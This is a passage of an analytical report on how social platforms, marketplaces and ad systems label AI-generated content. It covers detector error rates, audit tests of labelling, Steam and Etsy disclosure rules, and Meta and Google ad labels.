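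heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated* blamed the mistakes on AI that was bad at recognising AI images. The evidence suggests a different cause. Meta's case study, Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, acknowledges that content with only minor AI edits was getting the "Made with AI" label, which surprised many creators. In such cases, the provenance signal could be correct and the label still wrong. Editing software had recorded that a person used an AI feature, and Meta's label implied that AI had made the whole picture. A more accurate detector would not have fixed that.

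In July 2024, Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info", which people could click for more information. In September it moved the notice for edited content into a menu. These changes removed the implication that edited photographs were made with AI, but they also made the label less informative. Meta could have kept "Made with AI" for fully generated pictures and used "Edited with AI" for edited ones, although photographers might have objected to that label on a cropped photograph too.

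### How creators contest a label

According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, creators receive a notification in YouTube Studio when the company adds an AI label automatically. They can correct a wrong label by answering "No" to the question about AI use in the video's "Attributes" section. They cannot change labels that are based on C2PA metadata or YouTube's own tools, or that YouTube applied after a manual review.

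With this method, YouTube doesn't have to investigate every dispute, but dishonest creators can remove correct labels. To discourage this, YouTube can remove content or suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme if they consistently fail to disclose AI use.

The rule on C2PA metadata is less clear. The help page describes labels on any content with that metadata as permanent, while YouTube's May 2026 announcement limited the rule to metadata showing that content was fully AI-generated. Cameras and editing software can add C2PA metadata to real footage, so under the broader rule, a creator could not remove a wrong label from a real video with that metadata.

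### How many labels would be wrong?

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. At the June 2026 level of 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, and assuming as many human-made ones, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones each day.

Even these low error rates would produce many mistakes on a large social network. Suppose a site receives 100 million uploads a day and 10% of them are AI-generated. The table compares Deezer's rates with two less accurate detectors:

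| Detector | Daily uploads (AI / human) | AI items missed | Human items wrongly labelled | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's rates, music service | 90,000 / 90,000 | 180 | Under 9 | About 0.01% at most |
| Deezer's rates, large site | 10 million / 90 million | 20,000 | Up to 9,000 | About 0.09% at most |
| Misses 5%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 million / 90 million | 500,000 | 900,000 | 9% |
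| Misses 20%, wrongly flags 20% | 10 million / 90 million | 2 million | 18 million | 69% |

The last row matches the 80% accuracy that Wu and colleagues say many detectors fall short of. A detector that accurate would label more human work than AI work, because the site has nine times as many human uploads. Even a 1% error rate would put 900,000 wrong labels on people's work every day. If people appealed one in 100 of those labels and each appeal took ten minutes, staff would spend 1,500 hours a day on appeals.

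A platform can reduce wrong labels by labelling content only when its detector is very confident, but it will then miss more AI content. Deezer reduces errors by tagging whole albums instead of single tracks. This could help if the detector tags an album only after it flags several tracks. If one flagged track were enough, a ten-track human album would be up to ten times as likely as a single human track to get a wrong tag.

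### Why other detectors do worse

Deezer has an easier task than a social network. Its detector looks for artifacts, mostly inaudible traces that a particular AI model leaves in its music and that are rare in real recordings. Deezer needs examples of a generator's music to train the detector, and it can get them for the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio. It also looks only for fully AI-generated music, so it doesn't have to decide how much AI use warrants a label.

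A social network has to check photographs, videos and sound from many generators, including new ones and models that people have modified themselves. Users crop, filter and compress these files or record them from a screen, which can damage the traces of AI generation. Many posts also combine real footage with AI edits. Indicator reported in August 2026 that it found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

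Even people who study AI content disagree about how to classify it. When Rijsbosch and colleagues had pairs of experienced researchers classify 450 social media posts, the pairs agreed on 79 to 98% of them, depending on the question, and settled the rest through discussion. A detector trained on such judgements would learn from some uncertain answers, and a platform would have no definite way to resolve many appeals.

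### Who complains

A photographer whose picture is wrongly labelled can see the mistake and complain publicly, as Souza did. A viewer who believes an unlabelled fake usually never finds out, so the platform receives no complaint. A company that measured its mistakes by complaints would therefore worry more about wrong labels than missing ones, even if its missing labels misled far more people.

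## How much AI content do social media platforms label?

Viewers rarely notice a missing label, so researchers have checked for labels by posting AI-generated files to see which ones a platform would label, or by searching for AI-generated posts that other people had uploaded. Both methods suggest that platforms label more AI content than they did in 2025 but still miss a large share, including files that the generator had marked as AI-generated.

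### What the platforms promise

| Platform | What creators must declare | What the platform labels itself | Where the label appears | Can users see less AI? | Effect on reach or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Facebook | Realistic video and audio | Output of Meta's tools; files with standard signals | On the post, or in a menu if AI only modified it | No | None from the label; Instagram stops recommending unlabelled AI-generated profiles and, under a rule announced in December 2026, unlabelled realistic AI posts |
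| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people | Output of its own tools; files with C2PA credentials or its watermark; detector results | On the post | Yes, but not none | None from the label |
| YouTube | Realistic content that AI made or meaningfully altered | Output of its own tools; files with C2PA credentials; detector results | By the player or on the Short; in the description if unrealistic or slightly altered | No | None from the label; repeated failure to declare can cost revenue |
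| X | Only war videos by creators X pays | Output of Grok; other methods undisclosed | On the post | Not reported | 90 days without pay for an undeclared war video |
| LinkedIn | Not reported | Files with C2PA credentials | Not reported | No, but users can report "slop" | Posts judged to be slop reach fewer people |
| Pinterest | Not reported | Files with IPTC metadata or some C2PA credentials | Not reported | Yes, through a setting | Not reported |
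| Snapchat | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Wholly AI-generated videos left out of Spotlight recommendations |
| Substack | Nothing | Nothing until a reader runs a scan | In the scan result | No | None |

Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube require users to declare AI content only if it looks or sounds real. Meta, for example, asks for a declaration on a reel with a realistic AI voiceover but not on a cartoon-style landscape video. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who reviewed four platforms' rules in August 2026, point out that clearly stylised AI pictures of politicians can still do harm.

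These companies also promise that a label won't hurt the person who adds it. GearBriefly (2026) reports that TikTok's support page gives this assurance for any post that follows its other rules. Instagram has gone further by penalising missing labels. In May 2026 it introduced a voluntary "AI creator" label for accounts. On 31 August it renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and announced that it would stop recommending accounts fronted by an AI-generated person if they didn't have the label. Accounts that add the label themselves keep their reach, according to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*. In December Instagram announced the same penalty for unlabelled realistic AI posts, including still images, although Meta's help page doesn't require people to declare still images.

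X lets people label AI content but mostly doesn't require it. Its one disclosure rule, described in Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), dates from 3 March 2026 and applies to creators who receive a share of X's revenue. If they post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it, X stops paying them for 90 days, or permanently after a second offence. X finds offenders through metadata and Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. Users who earn nothing from X can post the same videos unlabelled without breaking a disclosure rule, although X separately bans some deceptive media.

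LinkedIn reads C2PA credentials in images and videos, but AI-written text usually has none. LinkedIn deals with text mainly by limiting its reach. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* reports that posts LinkedIn judges to be slop often reach only the author's direct contacts. At the end of July 2026, LinkedIn added a button for reporting a post that "seems like AI slop". According to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn says it has reduced AI slop by 40%*, members used the button more than a million times in its first weeks, and the visibility of posts identified as slop fell by 40%. That figure doesn't include slop that LinkedIn failed to identify. LinkedIn is also starting to tell authors when members flag their posts, but other readers still see no label.

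Since 2 August 2026, Snapchat has also refused to recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of public videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

Substack, a newsletter platform that takes a share of subscription income, leaves it to readers to check for AI. Since 21 July 2026, they have been able to scan new posts from a menu, and the detector Pangram estimates how much of the text AI wrote. *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* (McPhee, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Chris Best, as saying that the trouble starts when readers' expectations don't match reality. Writers can switch the scan off for any post. At first they had to run a scan themselves before doing so, but Substack dropped that requirement within days, after some writers objected to the feature.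 A writer can therefore easily avoid a public result that shows heavy AI use.

### Posting AI files to see what happens

In October 2025 Indicator reported the first large test of these promises. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own in-app tool, while Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, which should have been the easiest to recognise. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the findings and said that labelling would improve.

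In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest tied for first, labelling 67% each. According to IPTC's account of the study, LinkedIn missed only Meta's files and Pinterest missed only Google's. If Indicator posted similar numbers of files from each company, both platforms read two companies' signals perfectly and missed the third's, which would explain the tie. Each could have reached 100% without a better detector, by reading one more version of a standard signal.

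The September 2026 test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, from the universities of Maastricht and St Gallen, used more generators (ten) and fewer files (17). The researchers counted notices that appear only in a post's description as labels, and these seem to account for seven of the 36.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 | Labelled, September 2026 | Label on the post itself, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
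| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) | 8 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) | 4 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| All September uploads | | 61% (36 of 59) | 29 of 59 |

The two tests used different files, so the columns aren't strictly comparable, but Instagram's improvement is too large to dismiss. Five of the September files came from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used in March, and Instagram labelled all five on the post itself. At its March rate, it would have been unlikely to label even two.

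The other platforms' results are harder to interpret because each tool supplied at most one image and one video. A single upload accounts for six percentage points of TikTok's score and more than 12 of YouTube's. The researchers also posted from one account, on one day, using one prompt. Indicator found in March that the device someone uploads from can affect whether a label appears, which a single round of uploads wouldn't reveal.

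### Which files the platforms missed

In September the platforms missed 23 uploads. Five came from Luma, a video and image generator that puts a visible watermark on its output. The researchers found no machine-readable signal in Luma's files, so a platform could catch them only by analysing the picture. YouTube did label Luma's video, perhaps with its new detector, and Instagram put a notice in the description of Luma's image.

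The other 18 files all carried a machine-readable signal. Six of these misses involved Kling, a generator that records AI use in a metadata field called "AIGC", which the platforms mostly seem not to read. In ten others, the file had C2PA credentials that a free public tool could verify. TikTok and X each missed four of those, YouTube missed two, and Instagram missed none, although it put its notice for four of them only in the description.

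Each platform labelled everything from its own company's generator: Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube. That is only six uploads, but it is a clear change from October 2025. All the files that platforms failed to label now came from other companies' tools. For instance, X failed to label an image from Meta AI, and YouTube failed to label a video from Grok.

### Deepfakes that real people posted

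Test uploads are easy cases because the files come straight from the generator, undisguised. For a harder test, Rijsbosch and colleagues used fresh accounts to search the same four platforms for 20 keywords at the end of August 2026, and collected 10,722 public posts. Fifteen keywords covered subjects where a fake could do serious damage, such as "war", "police", "migrants" and "politician". The other five, such as "aigenerated", were likely to find posts that were open about using AI.

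The researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand, 400 from the risky searches and 100 from the AI searches. They counted a post as a deepfake if its images were artificial but could fool someone with little digital experience who watched once at normal speed. Using this standard, which they based on EU guidance, they found 75 deepfakes. Of the 43 from the risky searches, only 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label.

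The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views, and the sample included fabricated war footage and fake segments inside longer compilations of other material. Two to four weeks after the researchers collected the posts, one of the 75 deepfakes was gone from Instagram and three were gone from TikTok. All those on X and YouTube were still up.

With a sample of only 43, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%, even if the sample were drawn at random from everything such searches can find. Reported labelling rates for risky searches ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms, but roughly ten deepfakes from each is too few to rank the platforms.

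The sample could also be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to measure. The researchers classified a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Platforms had put AI labels on five posts where the researchers found no clear signs, which suggests that a surviving signal can identify AI content that careful reviewers miss. The sample also excludes posts that platforms had already deleted, or hidden so well that a new account wouldn't find them. If platforms remove many of the worst fakes, counting labels understates how much they do about AI content.

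Labels were much more common on the posts from the AI searches. People who write "madewithai" under a video may be more willing to declare that it is AI-generated and less likely to remove the signals that identify it. Platforms may also use the caption as evidence. Either way, posts by people who are open about using AI get labelled more often than posts by people who aren't, although viewers need the label most when the uploader says nothing.

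In the full collection, 34% of Instagram posts had an AI label, compared with 21% on TikTok, 12% on YouTube and 5% on X. The collection doesn't show how much AI content lacks a label, so Instagram may label better or may simply host more AI content. The platforms' own totals also can't be turned into a success rate without knowing how much AI content people uploaded. TikTok, for example, had labelled 1.3 billion videos by November 2025 and, according to C2PA (2026), more than 3 billion pieces of content by July 2026.

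Still, platforms are doing more of the labelling themselves. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had added about 40% of the labels, and the platforms had added the rest. In an August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that post AI content automatically, creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. Part of the change may be because the two studies covered different accounts. Newer posts were also more likely to have labels than older ones, and labelling rose sharply on YouTube for videos uploaded after June 2026, soon after YouTube introduced its detector.

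### Signals that don't survive the upload

Some labels are missing because most of the original signals that a video is AI-generated are lost by the time someone downloads it from one platform and posts it on another. In the September test, only TikTok consistently attached new signals when it added a label, both as metadata and as verifiable C2PA credentials.

TikTok's files show that a platform can pass on what it knows about a video, but other platforms get most of the benefit. If Instagram attached credentials to every AI video that people download from it, TikTok and YouTube could label those videos more easily. Instagram would benefit only if they did the same. Each company therefore has little reason to go first, even if it doesn't object to labels.

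TikTok announced an invisible watermark in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025). It applies to videos made with TikTok's own AI tools and to uploads that arrive with C2PA credentials. Only TikTok can read the watermark, which makes it harder for others to remove but also means that other platforms, such as Instagram, can't use it to identify AI content.

Meta helps to run C2PA, yet Indicator found in March that images and videos from Meta's AI website didn't seem to carry the coalition's credentials. In September, the Meta image that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested still had only IPTC metadata. X, the one platform that didn't label the image, may not look for that metadata.

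### Reluctance or neglect?

Realistic fakes without any signals are hard to find, which could explain many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes but not the ten uploads with valid credentials. A free website can read those credentials, so a company that can't has chosen to spend its engineers' time elsewhere, at least for now. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% in six months supports this, since the files it had missed in March carried standard signals that other platforms were already reading.

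Some companies may have read the signals without telling users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and is a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read the data but that it is "sometimes used for internal purposes and not displayed to users". He wants companies to adopt the standard, so he had no obvious reason to embarrass them. He didn't name the platforms or say what the internal purposes were.

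The scattered pattern of labelling fits neglect better than a plan to hide AI content to protect engagement. Platforms with such a plan would probably hide the content more systematically. TikTok would have little reason to label Adobe's video and not its image, and the companies would be most tempted to hide the output of their own generators, which they now label most reliably. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics at Berkeley, told Indicator that AI disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Neglect can also have commercial causes, because a missed label brings in few complaints and costs no revenue, so a manager with limited staff will usually fix something else first.

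Where a label appears is more clearly the platform's choice. On Instagram, 40% of the AI labels in the full collection appeared only in the post's description, as did 18% on YouTube. All the labels on TikTok and X were on the post itself, so phone screens don't prevent platforms from putting them there.

Platforms have innocent reasons for putting some labels in the description. YouTube does this for animation and slight alterations, which few people would mistake for a real recording. Instagram's notice there reads "Likely made with AI", which suggests that the company uses the description when it is less sure. That doesn't easily fit the Adobe and CapCut files, because their credentials left little room for doubt. Instagram's software may have failed to read the credentials and a detector may have flagged the files instead, which would explain why the labels were in the description.

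EU law requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's reports between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned "synthetic media", and nearly all of those were for removals or demotions. The database has no category for labels, so it can't be used to measure how much AI content platforms label.

### "AI town"

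In a July 2026 podcast interview quoted in The Verge's *Instagram’s Adam Mosseri*, Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said "I don't think we should filter out AI content" and that Instagram should instead tell people what is AI and what isn't. He thought that people who dislike AI content shouldn't have it in their feeds, and that people who love it should be able to have a feed that is "just AI town". Meta had already launched something close to that in September 2025 with Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app.

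On this view, a person who dislikes AI videos skips them, and the recommendation software learns to show fewer. Users can't switch AI content off, and they have to keep seeing some of it for the software to learn. TikTok gives people more direct control. After November 2025, it began testing a setting for AI-generated content in its "Manage topics" menu, where users adjust how much sport or dance they see. Fans of AI history videos can ask for more AI content and other users can ask for less, but nobody can remove it entirely.

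Pinterest has a setting for seeing less AI content. According to AI Directory's summary of a June 2026 article in The Verge, such options are hard to find, and The Verge's writer still saw many posts that looked AI-made. The Verge asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned to let people filter out labelled content. TikTok and Spotify didn't answer, Google had nothing to share, and Meta gave no comment that The Verge could quote.

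A company has a respectable reason to refuse to offer an AI filter. A filter that hid only labelled posts would have removed 14 of the 43 deepfakes from the risky searches and left the other 29 visible to people who thought they had switched AI off. Creators who declared AI use would also lose viewers, so fewer would probably declare it honestly. A detector could be used to hide unlabelled AI posts as well, but human creators would lose some of their audience with every false alarm.

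TikTok also has a commercial reason not to offer a complete filter for AI videos. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* cites a finding by Kapwing, a video-editing software company, that more than half the posts TikTok recommends to new accounts are low-effort AI videos. If that is roughly right, a complete filter would remove most of what new users see in their first minutes on the app, when they are deciding whether to stay. TikTok would need enough other videos to replace them. A filter that worked badly would show users how many AI posts the labels miss.

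Companies that offer their own AI tools have another reason to prefer labels to filters, because a filter would hide what their customers make with those tools. A label can leave that work visible and may even help to make AI content respectable. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* suggested that Meta's voluntary account label might be an attempt to normalise AI creators, so that they could later earn money and find audiences as other creators do. That is an outside analyst's guess, but it is consistent with the August rule, which lets AI-generated influencers keep their reach if they add the label.

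Mosseri has also argued that the people who make real photographs should eventually take over the marking of content. Engadget's *Instagram chief* reports that at the end of 2025 he predicted that AI images would overtake other images and that fingerprinting real media would be more practical than fingerprinting fake media. He may well be right about the engineering, since honest photographers have good reason to keep a signal that a faker would remove. This approach would also shift much of the work from Instagram to camera makers and photographers.

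When LinkedIn introduced the slop button, it also withdrew "enhance your post", a feature that rewrote members' drafts with AI and could produce the kind of writing LinkedIn was trying to keep out of their feeds. Its replacement proofreads a post without changing the writer's voice, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

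## What do marketplaces and advertising systems tell buyers about AI?

People who pay for a print or novel may feel cheated if they find out it was AI-generated, while someone who scrolls past an AI video loses only a few seconds. The marketplace usually earns a commission on each sale but bears little of the loss when a label puts a buyer off.

Suppose a marketplace takes 10% of each sale, and a seller offers a €20 print that costs €8 to produce. If 25 of 100 interested buyers decide not to buy it after learning that AI made it, the seller loses €10 in profit on each, or €250, and the marketplace loses €2 in fees on each, or €50. If 20 of those 25 then buy another €20 print on the same site, the marketplace loses only €10.

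Not labelling AI-generated content also costs the marketplace money, but later. If a customer who spent €100 a year feels misled and leaves, the marketplace loses €10 a year, as much as the label cost it. But many buyers never find out that the content was AI-generated.

Three large marketplaces ask sellers about AI in different ways:

| | Amazon's self-publishing service | Etsy | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
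| Who declares | Author or publisher | Seller | Game developer |
| What they must declare | AI-generated text, images and translations | Items created with the use of AI | AI content that players see or hear |
| Who sees the answer | Amazon; apparently not buyers | Buyers who read the description | Anyone who opens the game's page |
| Who checks | Software and human reviewers | Etsy can remove listings; no AI check described | Valve's reviewers before release; players can report a game |
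| What follows a false answer | Rejection or removal, with an appeal | Removal; the seller still owes the fees | No set penalty; staff look into reports |

### Amazon asks authors but apparently doesn't tell readers

Since 2023, Amazon has required authors to declare AI-generated content in books they publish through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service (Cader, 2023, *New KDP Guidelines Require Participants to Acknowledge AI-Generated Content*). The rule applies to new books and to old ones that an author edits and republishes. Amazon's *Content Guidelines* classify text by who produced the first version. A chapter that a chatbot wrote is AI-generated even if the author then rewrites much of it. If the author wrote the chapter and a chatbot polished it, it is AI-assisted and doesn't have to be declared. Two books could therefore contain similar amounts of AI wording,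 but only one author would have to declare it.

Amazon's guidelines require authors to "inform us" of AI content and don't mention telling readers. According to a vendor's guide for authors, Inkfluence AI's *Amazon KDP AI-Generated Content Policy 2026*, Amazon doesn't show this disclosure to buyers, and it doesn't affect search ranking or royalties. The guide is a weak source for such an important point, but its claim about buyers fits the wording of Amazon's rule.

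If the guide is right, authors lose nothing by answering honestly, so Amazon probably gets more truthful answers than it would if every declaration appeared beside the price. Readers don't benefit from those answers. Amazon could use them to decide which books to inspect, or to prepare for laws that require labels, but it gives no reason in its guidelines for collecting them. The company also has its own AI products to promote to authors, including trial versions of an audiobook tool with a "virtual voice" and a translation service.

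### Etsy's label for a drawing and a prompt

In July 2024 Etsy sorted everything it sells into four categories, based on whether the seller made, designed, handpicked or sourced the item. Digital Commerce 360's *New Etsy policies* (2024) reports that Etsy planned to show the category on each listing page. Modern Retail's *Sellers are cautiously optimistic about Etsy’s new labeling policy* (2024) adds that Etsy chooses the category from what the seller reports.

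Etsy, whose stated mission is to "Keep Commerce Human", uses the category "Designed by a seller" both for pictures that a seller generated with AI from an original prompt and for illustrations that someone drew by hand and scanned. Sellers must disclose their use of AI in the listing's description, which they write themselves, so a shopper who looks only at the category wouldn't learn about it. Etsy allows the sale of these pictures but not of prompt bundles.

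Etsy could easily add "with AI" to the "designed by" category, because sellers already have to disclose AI use. The omission may be innocent, since Etsy drew up the categories while trying to crack down on mass-manufactured goods, and "designed by" does separate a seller's own poster from a resold one.

Etsy also has trouble with simpler declarations, such as that an item is handmade. The British consumer group Which? found a supposedly handmade bookshelf on Etsy for £60 and the same one on the Chinese wholesale site Alibaba for £10, according to *Etsy sellers duping buyers with 'handmade' items*. Anyone can catch that kind of lie by finding the item elsewhere, but an AI generator makes a new picture each time, so there may be no second listing to find.

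### Steam shows players what developers declare

Valve, which runs the PC games shop Steam, has required developers to disclose their use of AI since January 2024. The disclosure form separates content made with AI during development from content AI generates while someone plays. For the second kind, developers must also explain how they stop the AI from producing anything illegal. When it announced the rules, Valve said it would include much of each answer on the game's store page, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024).

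Before a game's release, Valve's staff compare the developer's answers with the game and its store page, according to Valve's *Content Survey*. This works well for sex and violence, which reviewers can see, but they usually can't tell when AI made a wall texture. The accuracy of the AI answers therefore depends mostly on developers' honesty and reports from players.

In January 2026, Valve narrowed the AI disclosure form that developers fill in for Steam. The old form covered any art, code or sound made with the help of AI. The new one covers content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. A developer who uses AI only to write code faster probably has nothing to declare. Valve still expects a yes or no answer, and that answer also covers pictures on the store page, according to GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy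 while keeping generative content disclosure intact*.

Some developers now seem to declare more than they have to. The page for a *Tomb Raider* remake carries an AI notice, although its studio describes the finished content as human-crafted. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* points out that such a game shouldn't need a notice under the January rule. The studio may have misread the form or decided that an unnecessary notice was safer than an accusation of hiding something.

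### Half of new games

CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) covers a community analysis of 63,600 games, which found AI notices on 1.7% of games released in January 2024 and 49.9% of those released in October 2026. A separate count, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, found them on 20.1% of games from 2025 and 41.0% of games from 2026 so far. That share doubled even though Valve had narrowed its disclosure rule.

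These counts measure what developers disclose, so they could rise because developers become more honest or because they use more AI. They also vary with the games chosen. In June 2026, only about a fifth of the demos in Next Fest, Steam's showcase for upcoming games, had an AI notice (Washenko 2026, *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*). Perhaps many developers who rely heavily on AI publish quickly and skip the demo.

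According to We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, 65.6% of released games with a notice used AI for two-dimensional images, 28.9% for marketing material and 13.9% for code. Only 2.2% generate content with AI during play. The same notice can cover anything from a translated menu to characters voiced by a chatbot, so players have to read the developer's statement to find out how a game uses AI.

### Do AI notices hurt sales?

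*Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) reports that games that disclose AI have fewer positive reviews on average. The notice is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because small independent studios account for most of the increase in disclosures, and their games tend to sell fewer copies and so get fewer reviews. Chen also reports that games with more than 1,000 reviews are less likely to disclose AI, which fits this explanation but could also mean that large studios are less willing to admit using it.

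Comparing games of the same type, price and studio size would give a better answer. Following individual games would be better still, because developers can add a notice after release, and sales before and after could show the notice's effect. Valve has the sales records to do this. For now, the closest evidence from buyers spending their own money is Wang and Liang's Kickstarter study, in which funding for AI-related projects fell after a disclosure rule took effect.

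In June 2026 Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, called Steam's AI disclosures a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that makes success "much, much, much harder" for a developer (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). Epic runs a rival games shop and would benefit if developers resented Steam's rules, though Sweeney may also believe what he says.

Sweeney's complaint depends on many players refusing a game once they know it uses AI, which is also the best reason to tell them. The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026) lists the composer Joris de Man and the developer Mike Bithell among those who say players should know, and Techdirt's *No, Tim Sweeney, Valve Isn’t ‘Irresponsible’ For Having An AI Disclosure Tag* (2026) defends Valve. Sweeney has a stronger case where the notice is too crude. A player who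 uses the browser extension that GamingOnLinux (2026) recommends for highlighting AI games may skip a game whose developer used AI only to translate the menus, without reading the statement that explains this.

People who make games mostly agree with Valve on disclosure. Chen cites a March 2026 survey in which 88.4% of industry workers supported disclosure, and close to half disagreed with limiting it to content that players consume. This support makes sense because developers who don't use AI gain when a rival's game carries a notice.

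Valve can also impose a rule that annoys some developers with less risk of losing them than a shop with stronger rivals would face, because a developer who leaves Steam gives up a large share of PC players. Half of all new games now carry a notice that is supposed to hurt them, which suggests that many developers either save more with AI than they lose from the notice or don't think they lose much.

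### Pictures in bulk

Stock-image libraries, which license pictures to publishers and advertisers, initially disagreed about how to handle AI-generated pictures. In September 2022 Getty Images stopped accepting them, citing unsettled copyright questions. Shutterstock also refused them from contributors but arranged to sell pictures made with OpenAI's generator. Adobe Stock decided that December to accept AI-generated pictures if contributors labelled them.

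Customers of a stock image library pay partly for confidence that nobody will sue them over a picture, so they have a reason besides taste to care where an image came from. The library therefore has a stronger reason to ask than a shop that sells posters. Shutterstock's policy also meant that Shutterstock, rather than contributors using free generators, would earn the money from AI images.

AI images don't necessarily reduce a marketplace's income. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang et al., 2023) examines an online market for commissioned art after generative AI arrived. Prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and the artists already working there gained most. The new demand came mainly from individuals, and the paper rules out the explanation that newcomers using AI had taken over the artists' share of the market.

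A company that takes a commission would gain from the higher revenue. In the model by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, AI could lower a platform's income because it replaced human work without bringing in new customers. The artists in the commission market may have benefited partly because a skilled person still had to fix what generators produced in 2023. The study of that market measured the effects of AI's arrival, not of labels, so it can't show how customers would have reacted to a label on each picture.

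### Who loses when an advertisement carries a label

Advertising platforms have more to lose from labels than shops do, because many of them are paid by the click. Suppose 1,000 views of an ad bring ten clicks at €0.50 each, or €5. If a label cut clicks by 31.5%, as in the field test described earlier, those views would bring in €3.43. The platform could then limit its loss to €0.50 by giving the first advertiser's space to another whose ad earns, say, €4.50.

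The large platforms also offer AI tools that make ads cheaper to produce, and they want advertisers to use them. All three of the companies below nevertheless have rules on AI ads:

| | Meta | Google | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Label for significant use of Meta's AI tools, and for outside files with standard signals | Disclosure for ads from Google's AI tools, and a few other cases | No automatic label described for ads |
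| Up to the advertiser | A checkbox, in some places with AI laws | A label setting for ads made elsewhere | TikTok's switch or the advertiser's own notice; one is compulsory |
| Where viewers see it | In a menu; sometimes beside "Sponsored" | In a menu; on the ad in the EU, India and New York | At the bottom of the ad throughout |
| If the advertiser says nothing | Meta labels what it detects | Google labels some ads anyway | TikTok rejects or restricts ads it catches |

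All three have stricter rules for some political advertising or treat it separately, and Google has required advertisers to disclose synthetic content in election ads since 2023.

### Meta labels more ads, less visibly

Meta began labelling ads made with its own AI tools in 2024. Pavón (2025), in *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*, explained that the label could appear either in the three-dot menu at the corner of an ad or next to the word "Sponsored". If Meta's tools had added a photorealistic person, the label always appeared next to "Sponsored", where people could see it without opening the menu.

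On 1 June 2026 Meta updated the statement to say that it would now also detect ads made with other companies' AI tools, and would put the "AI info" label for all of these ads in a new "About this ad" section behind the three dots, which Pavón called "an easily accessible place". The current help page no longer includes the promise about photorealistic people, and says only that the label will "sometimes" also appear next to "Sponsored". The British version still includes that promise and says that ads made with outside tools get no label, so either the rules differ between countries or Meta hasn't updated one of the pages.

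Neither Pavón nor the help pages describe a way for advertisers to refuse an automatic label. But detecting content made with outside tools relies on C2PA metadata, according to Social Media Today, and taking a screenshot removes that metadata. Small edits such as resizing or colour correction don't trigger a label.

Advertisers who declare AI use may be worse off than those who don't. Jon Loomer's *AI Disclosure Checkbox, ChatGPT Attribution, and More* quotes Meta's guidance that in some places with AI laws, advertisers can declare AI use themselves, and the label then appears next to "Sponsored". If they don't declare it and Meta detects it, the label goes in the menu. Loomer, who advises advertisers, writes about the steps needed to find it there: "No one will go through those steps, and Meta knows that." He still tells advertisers to tick the box, because the law may require it. Instagram's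 December rule for ordinary posts instead penalises people who don't declare AI use.

### What an advertiser can refuse at Google

On 9 July 2026, Google added a "How this ad was made" panel that shows whether AI created or edited an ad. People can open it from the three-dot menu or information icon on ads in Search, YouTube and Discover (Sharma, 2026, *Expanding AI transparency in ads*).

Sharma promises automatic disclosure whenever advertisers use Google's generative AI tools, but Google's *AI Transparency in ads* mentions automatic labels only for "some ads" that its products generate. For ads made elsewhere, advertisers choose whether to label an asset, according to PPC Land's *Advertisers face mandatory AI ad labels across Google's five platforms*.

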